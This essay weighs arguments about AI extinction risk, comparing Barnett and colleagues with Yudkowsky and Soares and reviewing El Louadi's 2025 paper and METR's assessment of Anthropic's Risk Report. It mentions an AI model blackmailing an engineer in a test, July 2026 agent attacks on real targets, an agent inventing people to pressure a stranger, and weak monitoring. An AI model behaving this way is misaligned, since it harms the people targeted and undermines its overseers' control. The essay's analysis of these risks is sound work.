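Barnett and colleagues object to the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares offer as well as to their use of parables. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended, much as evolution produced humans who like ice cream. As evidence, they list cases such as a Claude model that blackmailed an engineer in a test and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that nothing on the list is alien. They argue that blackmail and antisemitism are human vices, so the cases fit the theory that AI systems pick up human drives better than the theory that they acquire alien ones.

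They are right that the list is poor evidence of alien minds. But people do almost everything, so a theory of "human drives" is also hard to refute. As a commenter on the essay observed, a machine needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish human who became superintelligent would also be frightening.

Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. They argue that if a friendly chatbot may only be acting friendly, no amount of friendliness can count against the theory. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. But we trust the cookies because many colleagues have had the chance to poison us and hardly any have done so, and we have no such record for machines that could take over if they tried.

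Barnett and colleagues' most substantial argument is that training an AI differs from natural selection. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain very little of what ends up in an adult brain, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. That should give developers much finer control over the result. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like bringing up a child, and a child raised where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably grow up to think so too. If they are right, natural selection is the wrong precedent for Yudkowsky and Soares to use, and that would weaken the pair's case whatever one thinks of their parables.

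Yudkowsky and Soares say that people will get only one try, because a superintelligence that wants to kill us will succeed. Barnett and colleagues answer that a machine can be neither helpless nor all-powerful, with many levels of power in between. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They say AI systems will pass through a similar stage, and people can correct them as they go. The July 2026 attacks by AI agents on real targets fit this account fairly well, since people noticed, survived and studied what had gone wrong. But the attacks don't show that corrections will still work on a much more capable system.

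Another commenter thought it silly to demand experiments at all, because if an argument implies that a danger will appear only in very capable systems, we should expect not to see it in weaker ones. That is logically correct, but a theory that predicts nothing unusual until it is too late gives other people little reason to believe it. Barnett and colleagues reasonably ask for a prediction about today's systems that could turn out to be false, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof.

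### One year later

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi compared each link in the argument that runs from Good to Bostrom with the record. El Louadi concluded that no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or a lethal misalignment that engineers couldn't fix, called current models "narrow", and said that people had devised every major advance in their design.

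Parts of this are now out of date. "Narrow" is a poor description of models that can write software and solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The claim that AI systems don't behave strategically was already doubtful in 2025, given the blackmail tests, and it is harder to defend now that an agent has invented several people to put pressure on a stranger. AI systems also write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research. That falls short of the runaway self-improvement Good described, but the companies take the possibility seriously. Automated research is one of three main dangers in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026).

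El Louadi's remaining claim still holds, as no misaligned AI has caused a catastrophe.

One of the paper's graphs was misleading from the start. El Louadi argued that progress was slowing because yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. But the best models were already scoring around 90%, so they had few points left to gain. A student who goes from 90% to 93.6% makes over a third fewer mistakes.

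El Louadi also argued that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical. For most of that time, computers couldn't hold a conversation, so their failure to redesign themselves is very weak evidence about the machines of 2026.

The lack of a catastrophe so far could mean that AI systems are safe, or only that they can't yet do much damage. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first looked into this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026 it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report, which had said that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities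 were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had looked from outside.

This judgement is reassuring about 2026 but rather worrying about later years. If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, they will become less safe as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too. The judgement also weakens the argument that Barnett and colleagues base on millions of friendly conversations, because a model that couldn't succeed at anything worse would probably be friendly too.

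### Premises or worldviews?

The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel thinks the two sides have different worldviews, in which beliefs about intelligence, technology and the future support one another, so arguing over one premise at a time misses the main disagreement. METR's review shows how this could work. Someone who expects AI to develop like other technologies can read it as confirmation that the risk is low, while someone who expects superintelligence can read it as a warning that the protection will soon run out.

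The 2024 study fits her argument well. After months of discussion, the participants couldn't find a question about the next few years whose answer would change their views much. If their conclusions had depended on one premise, they should have found it. But another possible explanation is that events before 2030 may reveal little about the risk in 2100. In that case, even two people with the same worldview could fail to find such a question.

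The podcast study supports the opposite conclusion. On average, the models found fewer than two root disagreements for each pair of speakers, which suggests that a few specific premises account for most of the disagreement. However, the method breaks arguments into premises, so it was always likely to find disagreements between premises. The models also identified root disagreements by predicting whether settling one disagreement would resolve another. The participants in the 2024 study predicted their own responses, and they expected to change their minds very little.

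Some disagreements in the podcast study do look like what Samuel has in mind. When the models compared Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, one of the two root disagreements was about whether arguments for extinction from AI can be tested. Andreessen considers them unfalsifiable and therefore not science, while Yudkowsky thinks he has described a specific way a machine could escape. New facts about AI won't settle this until the two men agree on what would count as evidence.

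Worldviews are less rigid than this suggests, though, since experts multiply their estimates by five when asked to assume rapid progress. People also combine beliefs usually assigned to opposite camps. Marcus rejects the extinction scenario but thinks the people warning of it are sincere. In 2016, Schmidt expected us to switch off a dangerous machine. In 2023, he said that AI posed an existential risk, but he was worried about malicious people using it and still not about a superintelligence.
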